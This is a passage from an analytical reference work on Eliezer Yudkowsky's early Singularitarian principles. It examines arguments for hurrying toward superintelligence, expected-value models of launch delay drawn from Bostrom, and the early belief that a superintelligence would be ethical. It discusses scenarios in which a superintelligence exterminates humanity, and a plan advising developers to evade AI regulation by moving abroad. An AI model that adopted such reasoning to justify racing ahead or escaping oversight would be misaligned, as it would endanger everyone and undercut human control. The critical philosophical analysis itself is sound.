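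Growth raises a harder problem about who survives. One of the possible futures he listed in 1998 is "The Archive", in which nothing of a person's old personality remains past a certain level of superintelligence. Computers might keep earlier versions of the person running as backups, so that the one who first saw the new world would always be around. He thought this future unlikely, but probably the most fun from a human point of view. In it, a person who keeps growing may no longer be the one whose death the argument was meant to prevent, and the versions that remain recognizably human have stopped growing.

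He also ranked the ultimate good above Apotheosis. He wrote that he refused to hope for an Apotheosis that "contravenes the ultimate good", though he could hope that the ultimate good would turn out to be an Apotheosis. If morality had no objective basis, he would choose Apotheosis as his meaning for the time being. Under the principle of Intelligence, he gave a different "ultimate reason" for being a Singularitarian, which was that at least one fundamental argument remained for a greater mind to discover. The 150,000 daily deaths explain how he came to the cause, but he was prepared to learn that something else mattered more than preventing them.

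### Freedom from guilt

The Apotheosis passage also describes how the work affected Yudkowsky. He wrote that people tell us not to think about all the suffering in the world because it would crush our minds. He said he could accept the reality of child abuse, torture and poverty because he was working to stop them, "All of it. Permanently." He claimed he could look any abused child, starving beggar or cancer patient "squarely in the eye". Adapting a phrase from the humorist Douglas Adams, he said he was free of the background guilt that comes from just being alive in Western civilization. He called this "a nice feeling" and said that all it required was to "try to help save the world".

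The relief comes from trying, so a person can feel it for a whole career even if the work never helps anyone. It is therefore a poor guide to whether the work is useful, and a person whose conscience is already clear has one less reason to check.

Yudkowsky also meant the passage to comfort others. He wished unhappy people everywhere could know that somebody was working to end whatever tormented them, though he promised them nothing.

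### A duty or an invitation?

An argument that some kind of work does the most good does not show that anyone must do it unless people also ought to do the most good they can. The Principles never state that premise. Globalism does not require altruism, and Singularitarians are free to reject Apotheosis, which Yudkowsky said need not be everyone's first priority. He wrote the Apotheosis passage in terms of hopes and wishes, such as the hope that even the most selfish transhumanists would enjoy making other people gods at least as much as becoming gods themselves.

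Several transhumanist philosophies treated selfishness as the foundation of ethics, and he told readers from outside the movement that this was why he took such care not to criticize it. A creed that began with a duty to strangers would have put off some of those transhumanists from the start.

The essays are more demanding. In 1996, Yudkowsky announced an Interim Meaning of Life that is a command. The FAQ says that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". A later reader of his early work, posting in *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, thought he had concluded that the Singularity is the meaning of life.

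The word "interim" matters here, because Yudkowsky did not claim to know what life is ultimately for. He also accepted that it might be for nothing. In 1998 he wrote that this possibility "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations", and the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Let p be the probability that something really matters, and let V(a) be the value of an action a if it does. If nothing matters, every action is worth zero, so

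expected value of a = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(a)

As long as p, the probability that life has meaning, is above zero, lowering it reduces the value of every action in the same proportion and leaves their ranking unchanged. Someone who thinks life is probably meaningless should therefore act as if they were sure it had meaning. This argument is valid, but it does not establish which actions have the most value. To fill that gap, Yudkowsky suggested that humanity may be too young a species to understand the ultimate grounds for its choices, so the sensible course is to rely on intelligence and create more of it.

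Even this gives humanity a purpose but doesn't specify what any one person owes. Yudkowsky took on his own share voluntarily, telling the Extropians in December 1996 that there were certain problems he had "chosen to claim as my personal responsibility". Yet in the same message he asked his critics what they had done, and then, "What's your excuse?", which implies that they should have done something too.

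The creed is therefore best understood as an invitation that becomes a duty for some who hear it. An egoist who declines only loses a chance at godhood. But someone who already believes he should prevent suffering when he can, and who is convinced by the argument, can no longer excuse himself by saying there's nothing he can do. He can clear his conscience by joining in, but if he does nothing, he may well feel guiltier than he did before hearing the argument.

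### People who need help now

The starving beggar is an awkward example for Yudkowsky, because anyone with spare food can help him today. The beggar could not wait for the Singularity, which the 1996 letter on nanotechnology predicted for about 2025. At 55 million deaths a year, about 1.6 billion people would die before then.

Some of those people needed only treatment that already existed. In Notre Dame Magazine's *If we fail to act*, a doctor describes a 26-year-old patient in Haiti called Joseph. In March 2003, four men spent four hours carrying him five miles on a makeshift stretcher to a public clinic, where he arrived too stuporous to answer the physician's questions. The doctor is writing about the thousands of people who die unattended every day, and insists that "Much can be done to avert these deaths." Step 2 of the argument hardly applies to them, because they lack access to knowledge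 and equipment that other people have.

The best reply is that not everyone has to do the same work. Many people already practiced medicine in 2000, and very few were trying to build a greater-than-human intelligence, so one more person might achieve more in the neglected field without any clinic having to close. Yudkowsky did not ask everybody to join him, and nothing in the Principles stops a Singularitarian from giving money to a hospital. This reasonably defends a choice of career if the neglected work has a real chance of succeeding. It is a much weaker defense of the claim to a clear conscience, because someone who could have fed the beggar and did not has no good answer to give him, whatever their work.

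### Stakes that swamp every other duty

Step 5 compares kinds of work by how much evil they could remove, and on that measure nothing competes with ending all of it. A fair comparison also has to include the chance of success. Suppose that the death toll stays at 55 million a year for fifty years, which makes 2.75 billion deaths, and that a superintelligence would prevent them all. Suppose too that one person's work raises the chance of getting that superintelligence by one in a million. The expected benefit is

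2,750,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,750 lives

Few doctors could match that. But one in a million is only an assumption, and nobody knows how to measure the real figure. If it is one in a billion, the benefit drops to fewer than three lives. The comparison depends almost entirely on a guess, and the person guessing usually has a favorite project. If he guesses high, keeping a promise to a friend or spending an afternoon with a sick parent will seem like a waste of time he could have spent saving lives.

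Taking Apotheosis literally makes this worse, because it promises endless life. If endless life has infinite value, then anything with a chance above zero of bringing it about has infinite expected value. That includes work on the Singularity, but it also includes running a hospital, which has some tiny chance of saving a child who grows up to write the AI. Expected value can then no longer rank one kind of work above another, and step 5 loses its support.

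Yudkowsky gave the basis for a good reply elsewhere in the Principles. He wrote that ethics "has its roots in uncertainty" when explaining why Singularitarians should not suppress other people's technologies. He argued that ends do not justify means because "so often in human life the end fails to materialize", or turns out to be worthless to the people it was supposed to help. Human-level minds with evolved emotions, in his view, cannot trust themselves to navigate the future without safeguards. This implies that someone who calculates that the stakes justify lying or stealing should doubt the calculation before doubting the rule against doing so.

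He offered this as a reason for leaving nanotechnologists alone, but it applies equally to anyone building an AI. It is a sound limit on what Singularitarians may do to other people, but it does not settle how much they owe them. A Singularitarian could keep every rule and still neglect everyone around him for the sake of a very small chance.

### Evils that a lack of intelligence does not cause

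Yudkowsky's list of evils includes cruelty, injustice, poverty, torture and tyranny, which are hard to see as failures of intelligence. A torturer knows what he is doing, and a government may keep people poor because somebody profits from it. Paul Farmer, a Harvard physician who also practiced in rural Haiti, argued that political and economic forces there had determined who was at risk of AIDS and tuberculosis. He thought the same forces lay behind most forms of extreme suffering, "from hunger to torture and rape". If he is right, many of the deaths in Yudkowsky's daily toll resulted from how other people used their power.

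However, a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A vaccine prevents smallpox even though the lack of one doesn't cause the disease. The argument depends only on the claim that a greater intelligence could stop tyranny, and Yudkowsky did not rely on cleverness alone for this. He blamed the world's evils on "Murphy's Law, blind hate, negative-sum selfishness" and expected technologies powerful enough to crush human stupidity "like an eggshell". The Sysop he described to den Otter in 2000 would simply have prevented people from harming each other.

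This reply saves step 3, but it makes the argument much more political. An AI can end tyranny only if it has power over the tyrants, and an AI with that much power is a government. Somebody then has to decide what it should forbid, and more intelligence may not remove the reasons people disagree about that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously but rejects the view that people who succeed in "aligning" an AI, or giving it the goals they intend, can leave every other problem to it. The paper argues that they should prepare for a wider range of challenges.

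Yudkowsky's promise to end all of it is also hard to reconcile with his hope, in the revised Principles, that a friendly superintelligence might respect every human being's choices. Such a superintelligence could stop a torturer from hurting anyone, but it would have to leave him as cruel as before unless he chose to change.

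## The case for speed

Yudkowsky explained under the principle of Solidarity why he wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible". He thought that somebody would build a superweapon if nobody built a superintelligence first. He also thought that delay would leave humanity with the same choice while people died of old age, and that any attempt to enforce a delay would push the work into secrecy and worse hands.

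### A superweapon or a superintelligence

The superweapon he feared was nanotechnology, meaning molecule-sized machines that can build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He believed its development would "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war". Self-copying machines ("grey goo") might also get loose by accident, but in *The Plan to Singularity* he called deliberate military use far more likely and far deadlier.

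Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can only choose which comes first. The order matters because a nanotechnological war would leave nobody to write an AI, while a superintelligence could stop the war from starting. In the Plan, he defined the goal as at least one transhuman "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". He made a modest claim for superintelligence, writing that an intelligence can have a conscience, so at least it would not be "blindly destructive".

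This is a reasonable way to choose between two dangers if both are certain to come, since even a poor chance with an AI is better than a certain nanotechnological war. But a war that is likely within a few decades may still be unlikely in any particular year. A team that could improve its odds by taking another year would have to weigh that improvement against the risk of war during that year, and Yudkowsky did not make this comparison.

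Another reason, which he described as probably his strongest, was that creating a greater intelligence seemed to him a natural stage in the life of any intelligent species. He argued that if humanity survives another thousand years, somebody will build an AI or start altering brains, whatever safeguards are in place. In a million years, evolution would produce a greater intelligence anyway. In a few hundred billion, the universe will become unlivable unless some intelligence intervenes. So humanity cannot go on forever with minds like ours. All this may be true, but it supports creating a Singularity eventually, not quickly. A society that took two centuries to create one would still do so well within the thousand years he allowed.

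The Fermi paradox, the question of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations among so many stars, also troubled him. He reasoned that if a species could continue indefinitely at the human level, an earlier one would already have filled the universe, including Earth. He concluded that something must happen to every species, even those that tried to avoid it with more discipline than humans could muster. Yet he admitted that he could think of no outcome for an intelligent species, good or bad, that fit what astronomers see. The paradox does not support the case for speed, because whatever happened to the other species may have happened when they built a superintelligence.

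The race is therefore the only source of urgency in this part of the argument. Yudkowsky set his target dates for a seed AI, 2005 or at the latest 2010, by guessing when nanotechnology would become dangerous. He admitted that both technologies might develop more slowly, but wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020, so the sensible plan was to hurry.

Nanotechnology developed much more slowly than he feared, and nobody has yet built weapons of the kind he described. Engineered diseases could take their place in his argument, and so could nuclear war, which he considered a real possibility and expected to set civilization back by ten to fifty years. The argument depends on the total yearly risk from all such causes, and he never estimated that risk.

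### What a delay would change

Yudkowsky then asked what the point would be of leaving the issue to a later generation, even if people could. Humanity would still face the same basic choices, he argued, and the delay would condemn many living people to die of old age. He wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay that way "right up to Apotheosis, thank you very much".

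The point about his grandparents is hard to dispute if a superintelligence really would cure aging. The point about the options is much weaker. A later generation would also have to choose between building a superintelligence and going without one, but the chances of success might be different. If engineers had learned in the meantime how to make an AI's goals benevolent, that generation would be taking a smaller risk.

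In early 2000, Yudkowsky had little reason to expect delay to help, because he still regarded an advanced AI's motives as a coinflip. Waiting is pointless if nobody can improve the odds. Friendly AI was a proposal for improving them, but the phrase "as fast as possible" remained in the revised Principles of April 2001.

His remaining objection was that governments could significantly delay the work only through coercion. He expected coercion to make the eventual outcome worse, for example by ensuring that "rogue states or terrorists" developed the key technologies in secret. He made the same point about nanotechnology under the principle of Nonsuppression.

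### Why not block nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky asked himself why he had spoken out against banning or regulating nanotechnology, since slowing it down was the obvious remedy if it was the danger. Part of the answer was that Singularitarians came from a libertarian, science-fiction-reading culture that despised Luddites. He joked that if Luddites had always had their way, people would still be sitting in caves "wondering if rocks were edible". He granted that an intellectual heritage is not an argument, so he also offered four arguments for his position.

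His practical reason was that bans fail. A ban in the Western democracies would leave nanotechnology to rogue states and terrorists, just as refusing to develop nuclear weapons during the Second World War could have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. He favored stopping the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, but he called suppressing their development suicide.

The nuclear example supports his argument less than it seems to. The Americans who urged their government to build a bomb feared that Germany would get there first, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near one. A race can feel just as urgent when the rival has made little progress. His argument also leaves out how long other groups would take to do the work. If the best-funded laboratories obeyed a ban, the groups that ignored it would have less money and fewer experts, and would probably need more time.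 It may still be worse for a bad group to succeed late than for a good group to succeed early, but that depends on how long the delay is and how bad the group is.

Yudkowsky's own plans also help explain why a ban might fail. In the Plan, he advised Singularitarians to be ready to fight any attempt to regulate AI and to evade the regulations if they passed. He thought some plausible laws might be inconvenient enough to force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. This makes his objection that a law would only drive the work elsewhere awkward, because he was planning to move the work himself if such laws passed.

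The worry about mutual sabotage comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Yudkowsky thought transhumanists were in this position. For every person who loves technology A and believes technology B will destroy the world, there is probably another who believes the reverse. If each tries to block the other's favorite, they waste their effort, and both technologies pass to organizations with less foresight.

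Yudkowsky mentioned seeing arguments that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that a transhuman AI would inevitably exterminate humanity. A nanotechnologist who believes this expects an AI to kill her if nobody suppresses anything. If both sides succeed in suppressing each other, she loses nanotechnology but lives. She prefers mutual suppression, so she is not in a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky can change her mind only by convincing her that suppression would fail and somebody else would build the AI anyway, so the argument from sabotage depends on the practical one.

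His ethical reason was his distrust of human judgment, which also led him to deny that ends justify means. He compared steering the future by suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tires. He also thought AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. In case nanotechnology came first, the Plan called for designing a seed AI in advance, so that programmers could run it as soon as somebody built molecular-scale computers.

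This humility fits poorly with his confidence that nanotechnology would "inevitably" lead to war. He could reply that forcing others to stop requires more certainty than pursuing one's own project, but that principle is fair only when the project endangers nobody else.

Yudkowsky summed up the last reason as "Don't drop a match in a fireworks factory". He argued that fear of one technology spreads to others. A politician who had learned to regulate nanotechnology would move on to AI and to devices that connect brains with computers, so anyone who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end up with a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". He called public panic about the future the single greatest danger to all the futurists' projects. He may have been right about how politicians behave, but this reason can only persuade someone who already wants AI to be free of regulation,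 since a person who thinks AI is as dangerous as nanotechnology might welcome the bigger bill.

Yudkowsky compared the principle to anarchocapitalism, the view that private property and markets can replace the state. Anarchocapitalists reject starting a fight but allow self-defense. Singularitarians likewise must not initiate suppression, which means using coercion or trying to crush competitors instead of converting them. But any project that deliberately moves against theirs is "fair game for direct opposition". A Singularitarian could therefore argue against nanotechnology as much as he liked and try to beat it.

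### A model of one year's delay

Yudkowsky attached no numbers to his case for speed. A simple model, which is this reference's own illustration, helps to show which of his claims matters most. It counts only people now alive and ignores everyone who might be born later. Let

- p be the chance that superintelligence goes well if people create it now,
- p′ be that chance if they wait a year,
- s be the yearly risk of some other catastrophe that kills everyone,
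- d be the share of people who die in an ordinary year, about 0.9% in 2000.

Suppose that a superintelligence that goes badly also kills everyone. If people create it now, someone chosen at random has a chance p of living to enjoy a good Singularity. If they wait, that person must first escape both the catastrophe and an ordinary death during the year. So a year's delay pays only if

p′ × (1 − s) × (1 − d) > p

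Suppose a year of research raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.52. With a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe,

0.52 × 0.99 × 0.991 ≈ 0.510

This is more than 0.50, so the delay pays. Among six billion people, about 61 million more can expect to reach the good outcome. With a 5% risk,

0.52 × 0.95 × 0.991 ≈ 0.490

Delay is now the worse choice, and about 63 million people lose their place because of it. The two choices are equally good when the yearly risk is just under 3%. If waiting never raises the chance of success, it is never the better choice, however small the other risks are, because it only exposes the person to them for longer.

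Old age accounts for little of the urgency in these numbers. If the risk of catastrophe were zero, so that only ordinary deaths counted against waiting, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as the research raised the chance of success from 50% to about 50.5%. With a 5% risk of catastrophe, the research would have to raise it to about 53.1%. Yudkowsky's argument about his grandparents is more moving, but the race with nanotechnology accounts for most of the urgency.

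His grandparents would have had reason to disagree with the average person. Suppose someone their age has a 5% chance of dying within the year. Even if the risk of catastrophe is only 1%, waiting cuts that person's chance of reaching a good Singularity from 50% to about 49%. The same delay benefits a healthy twenty-year-old, who is very unlikely to die that year.

The claim about secrecy affects p′, the chance of success after the year's delay. If an enforced delay puts the work into the hands of terrorists, that chance may fall, and then the delay cannot be worthwhile. It may rise if researchers choose to wait and use the time well. Whether delay is good or bad therefore depends on who is waiting and what they do in the meantime.

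Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) studies the same trade-off more carefully. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent from the AI itself could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques could leave humanity worse off if it tempts such people to launch early.

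### Counting future generations

The model changes if people not yet born also count. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) began with an argument for haste that involves far larger stakes than any in the Principles. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If a century's delay in settling those stars loses that many lives, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion. By this estimate, speeding up technology seems to be the most urgent task for a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible.

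Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. A delay loses a sliver of the future, but extinction loses all of it. To see the scale, suppose that the good future would last a billion years. A one-point increase in the chance of getting it is then worth

1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

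That matches his statement that cutting the risk of such a final disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He gave utilitarians the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently cripple its potential.

This seriously weakens Yudkowsky's argument from old age. Suppose no other catastrophe threatens and waiting a century would raise the chance of a good Singularity from 50% to 51%. Nearly everyone now alive would die in that time, so someone who counts only their lives should refuse to wait, but someone who counts all future generations should gladly do so.

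Taking ordinary deaths out of the model does much less damage to the argument from the race. Delay is then worthwhile if p′ × (1 − s) > p. If it raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.52, it is still worthwhile at a 1% yearly risk but not at 5%, and the break-even risk rises only from about 3.0% to about 3.8%. Yudkowsky's claim that a superweapon will come first is a claim about safety, so a utilitarian who believed that claim and followed Bostrom's maxim would hurry.

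Yudkowsky's own priorities were closer to those of Bostrom's utilitarian than his remark about his grandparents suggests. Discussing what to do if nanotechnology came first, he wrote in the Plan that the "first priority" had to be the existence of the human species, and that the survival of individuals, including himself, came second. He proposed space stations where a fraction of humanity could outlast a war. He thought the survivors would eventually write an AI. Someone with those priorities should accept a great many deaths from old age for a small gain in safety.

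Bostrom also considered a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, in which our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and the loss of merely possible lives does not matter. On this view, extinction would take an average of about forty years of life from each of the six billion people alive, a disaster comparable to other great tragedies such as hunger and disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some living people would survive into an age of vastly longer lives below 1%, and they would benefit only if the technology arrived before they died. Someone who held this view should therefore put more emphasis on speed and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone, though Bostrom did not work out that balance in 2003.

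### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom (2026) worked out the case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His opponents included Yudkowsky, who by then wanted a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Critics of the technology often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom preferred to compare it to a risky operation for a heart patient who will slowly die without it, because everyone now alive is going to die anyway.

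His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching it. He took forty years as the average remaining life without it. With it, he supposed, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when

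(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the technology added only twenty years to the average life, the limit would drop to 33%, so the 97% figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. The calculation also treats a life thirty-five times as long as thirty-five times as good, but Bostrom observed that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

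Readers objected more strongly to leaving out future people. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, counted the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he called abhorrent in present circumstances. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on a very slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a serious objection to basing an entire ethics on the calculation. In the paper's discussion on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that he endorsed it all things considered. He thought it might form one part of a more plausible view and wanted to know what that part implied.

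Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom's next model lets them choose a date. He assumed a yearly risk of death of 2.5% before the launch (m₀) and about 0.07% after a successful one (m₁). The danger from the launch begins at some level c and shrinks at a constant rate r as safety research advances. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[c × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

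or zero if this comes out negative. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, and

t ≈ (1/0.105) × ln(0.5 × 0.130/0.0243) ≈ 9.4 years

The best delay varies greatly with how fast safety improves and how people value the future. These are Bostrom's results for a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if it happened today:

| Yearly fall in the danger | All years count equally | Later years count 3% less per year | Same discount, life after launch twice as good |
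|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 29.1 years | Launch now |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.2 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.5 years |

If safety improves quickly, the best delay is a few years, whatever the other assumptions. If it hardly improves, the best choice can change from launching now to never launching, depending on the discount rate, which people have no agreed way of choosing. Bostrom thought his adjustments did not overturn the basic result, but they do at this level of danger when safety improves slowly.

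The model's death rate also exaggerates the harm of a short wait. Bostrom got 2.5% by dividing one by forty, the average number of years that people have left. That works as an average over their remaining lives, but most of the deaths will come toward the end of that period. He gives the current toll as 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the roughly eight billion people alive. In the row where the danger falls by 1% a year, a year's wait raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%, which is more than the 0.8% who would die. With the real death rate, at least a short delay would be better in this case than launching at once, which is the model's result.

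In a fuller version, Bostrom separated the time it takes to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board, from any pause before its full use. He expected safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and get its help. In his scenarios, the danger falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, then more slowly. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In many cases it is also worth developing AGI sooner, so that this faster safety research can begin. He summarized this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

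He agreed with Yudkowsky that a badly arranged pause could do harm. His long list of risks included Yudkowsky's own objection that work could move underground or to less scrupulous developers. He also warned that an exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, that faster computers built during a pause could make later progress more explosive, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. He was more comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily uses its lead to take extra precautions and resumes when a competitor catches up. Such a pause involves no coercion, so it is allowed under the principle of Nonsuppression, and Yudkowsky's warning about secrecy does not apply.

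The seed AI that Yudkowsky planned might leave no time for a pause of this kind. In 1998 he had expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year after the first machine with transhuman scientific ability. A year would let Bostrom's researchers do much of their testing, but if they had only an hour, they would have to finish the safety work before the machine existed. They would then need to go slowly during the period that Yudkowsky most wanted to hurry.

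## Why a superintelligence was expected to be good

For several years, Yudkowsky thought it was safe to hurry to build a superintelligence because he believed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would know far better than we do what is right, and would do it. If so, nobody would need to choose the machine's values, and time spent choosing them would be wasted.

### Intelligence as "the essence of morality"

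The belief that a superintelligence would be good underlies the principle of Intelligence. In that principle, Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality, because intelligence is the essence of decision", and said it was the essence of decision because it was the essence of thought. He admitted that this was rather vague, but said that every way he knew of making it more concrete missed the point.

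He supported it with examples from history. He asked whether a dog could have understood an ape, or an ape a Neanderthal, and whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted Socrates, or Socrates the 1800s. Applying the same test to himself, he wrote that he would get everything wrong without what he had learned in the past five years, and that he expected at least as many fundamental arguments remained for him to discover.

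He also tried to show that nobody can consistently argue against the "sovereignty of intelligence". A critic has to use an argument that people in earlier ages had not thought of, and so admits that without it they would have got the question wrong. That concedes that better thinking leads to better answers about what to do, and the critic has no reason to suppose that the improvement stops with him.

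This is a good reason to be humble about present moral opinions, but a weaker reason to expect smarter minds to be morally better. Aristotle defended slavery, and he was surely cleverer than most of the people who reject it today. Better brains can't explain why people changed their minds about slavery, since by Yudkowsky's own account the brain had stayed the same for fifty thousand years. The chain of essences shows only that moral decisions require thought, which is also true of crimes such as forgery.

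Yudkowsky had once been much surer. In December 1996, he conceded to a critic on the Extropian list that his statement "The Powers will be ethical" sounded worshipful, but said that "20K of thinking about goal-based cognitive architectures" lay behind it. By April 2001, his revised Principles called it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical, but "unknown" whether a superintelligence's ethics would take the form of kindness and love.

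Under Apotheosis, Yudkowsky suggested that superintelligences might be right to break people up for their atoms, and that people enhanced enough to understand the issues would agree and commit suicide.

### The argument of the "Meaning of Life" FAQ

In his "Meaning of Life" FAQ, updated in 2000, Yudkowsky argued for creating a superintelligence on grounds that should hold even for someone with no idea what is ultimately right.

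It opens with a prediction. Yudkowsky did not think anyone would dispute that something smarter than a human might evolve, or that someone might create it, in a few million years. Anyone who accepts that "may as well accept" that technology will do the job, almost certainly within the reader's lifetime. He put the power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second, a hundred million times that of a home computer in 2000. IBM was planning a machine with 10¹⁵ by 2005, which would leave a gap of a factor of 100. At one doubling every two years, closing it takes

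2 × log₂(100) ≈ 13 years

or until about 2018. This covers only the hardware, and somebody would still have to write the program. But the short timetable is important to the moral argument, because it means that people who do not know what life is for might not have to work it out themselves. "Whatever the ultimate ends of existence," he wrote, "we might live to see them."

The moral argument had taken shape by December 1998, when Yudkowsky reduced it to three steps and defied the other Extropians to find a shorter chain of logic that did not assume its own conclusion:

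1. Start with no goals and no values.
2. Either every goal has zero value or at least one goal is worth something. If every goal has zero value, no choice matters, so ignore that case and act as if some goal is worth pursuing, although its content is unknown.
3. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out what the goal is, and it would act on what it found. So creating one is worthwhile, whatever the goal turns out to be.

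Step 2 relies on the same cancellation that Yudkowsky used to set aside the worry that life is meaningless. The argument depends mostly on Step 3. He said its two claims about superintelligence were very probable but too complex to justify there. He summed up the second by saying that he didn't see anything else for a superintelligence to do.

The argument resembles the advice to see a doctor before choosing a treatment, since the doctor knows more than the patient. That advice is sensible as long as the doctor wants the patient to get well.

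Yudkowsky also assumed that moral questions have unique answers, the same for every observer. He argued that if there were no such answers, he could do whatever he wanted without being truly wrong, including acting as if there were, which is what he wanted to do. An Extropian objected that morality might vary from one observer to another and still apply to Yudkowsky, in which case he could be wrong after all. The argument also works equally well for everybody else. If nothing is objectively right, people who would rather not be killed wouldn't be wrong to stop him.

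A little algebra shows what the three steps leave out. Let q be the chance that a superintelligence finds the right goal and pursues it, with a gain of G. Let z be the chance that nothing matters at all. Then there is a third case, with probability r, in which some outcomes really are better than others but the superintelligence pursues something else, at a loss of L. The expected value of building it is

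q × G − r × L + z × 0

The last term disappears, as Yudkowsky said, but the middle one remains unless r is zero, which his argument in effect assumes. Suppose q is 0.6, r is 0.3 and z is 0.1. If the loss is as large as the gain, building the machine is worth 0.3G. If the loss is three times as large, it is worth 0.6G − 0.9G = −0.3G, and nobody should build it.

Yudkowsky later saw the flaw in this argument himself. In a 2008 blog post, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he restated it as he had once used it against critics. According to the argument, anyone who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity had to believe either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, the critic had no grounds for objecting. This left out a third possibility, that wiping out humanity was wrong and a superintelligence would do it anyway. Yudkowsky explained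 that he had thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. He had not noticed that this was an assumption.

He found a smaller mistake in his treatment of zero. He had been treating utility as a substance that outcomes contain, but utilities only describe preferences among outcomes, so adding 100 to every utility changes no decision. A world in which everything is equally meaningful, with a utility of 100, can therefore be left out of the calculation, just as a meaningless world can.

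The younger Yudkowsky also had a reply to the old objection that pure logic can never produce an "ought", because an "ought" can only come from another "ought". He said that by the same reasoning, a real thing can only come from another real thing, so nothing should exist. Since things do exist, he concluded that the origin of morality was a mystery outside human concepts, probably linked to consciousness and some undiscovered physics, and left it for the superintelligence to solve. The comparison does cast some doubt on the objection, but no one can predict that a machine will acquire good values without understanding where values come from.

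### The Shiva-Singularity

In discussing the principle of Solidarity, Yudkowsky considered the worst case, in which people knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including every Singularitarian. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity", after a Hindu god associated with destruction, and wrote that it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". If people had to die, he saw much more point in dying to bring about something better than in dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

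He used this outcome to show that the best available action may still not be a good one. He was not predicting it, and he found it far less attractive than Apotheosis. He also advised his readers to think about the possibility openly, which would remove much of its "scare power" and make them more confident futurists.

Some people could accept being replaced in this spirit, much as parents accept that their children will outlive them, but only if the successor is worth dying for. The supposition is only that the superintelligence kills everyone. The word "better" comes from Yudkowsky's belief that it would be super-ethical, and without that belief the killing might achieve nothing.

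The comparison with old age is also unfair, because people who die of old age usually leave others alive, and a Shiva-Singularity would leave nobody. A war that killed everyone would be a closer comparison, but then the case depends on how likely the war is, as the case for speed did. Although humanity "could" share the goal, most people would presumably refuse, and Yudkowsky did not say what Singularitarians should do about them.

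### Whether physics fixes the outcome

In September 1999, during an argument on the Extropian list, Yudkowsky explained more definitely where a machine's good motives would come from. Billy Brown, a subscriber, had said that the laws of physics would determine the outcome, so he was not worried about causing a disaster that would not have happened otherwise. Another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, called this "remarkably contentless", since the laws of physics determine everything.

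Yudkowsky replied that "determined" can mean either caused or limited to one possible outcome. If he says that 2 + 2 = 5, physics has caused his answer by acting on his neurons, but it has not determined the answer in the second sense, in which the answer is 4. He and Brown supposed that ultimate goals are determined in the second sense, as sums are. The motives of a sane "Power" would be "copied directly from the logic of the Universe". Programmers might build an insane Power, but they could not dictate any Power's ultimate goals by the way they set it up. He thought that the vast majority of minds that failed to converge on sanity would not converge on anything else either.

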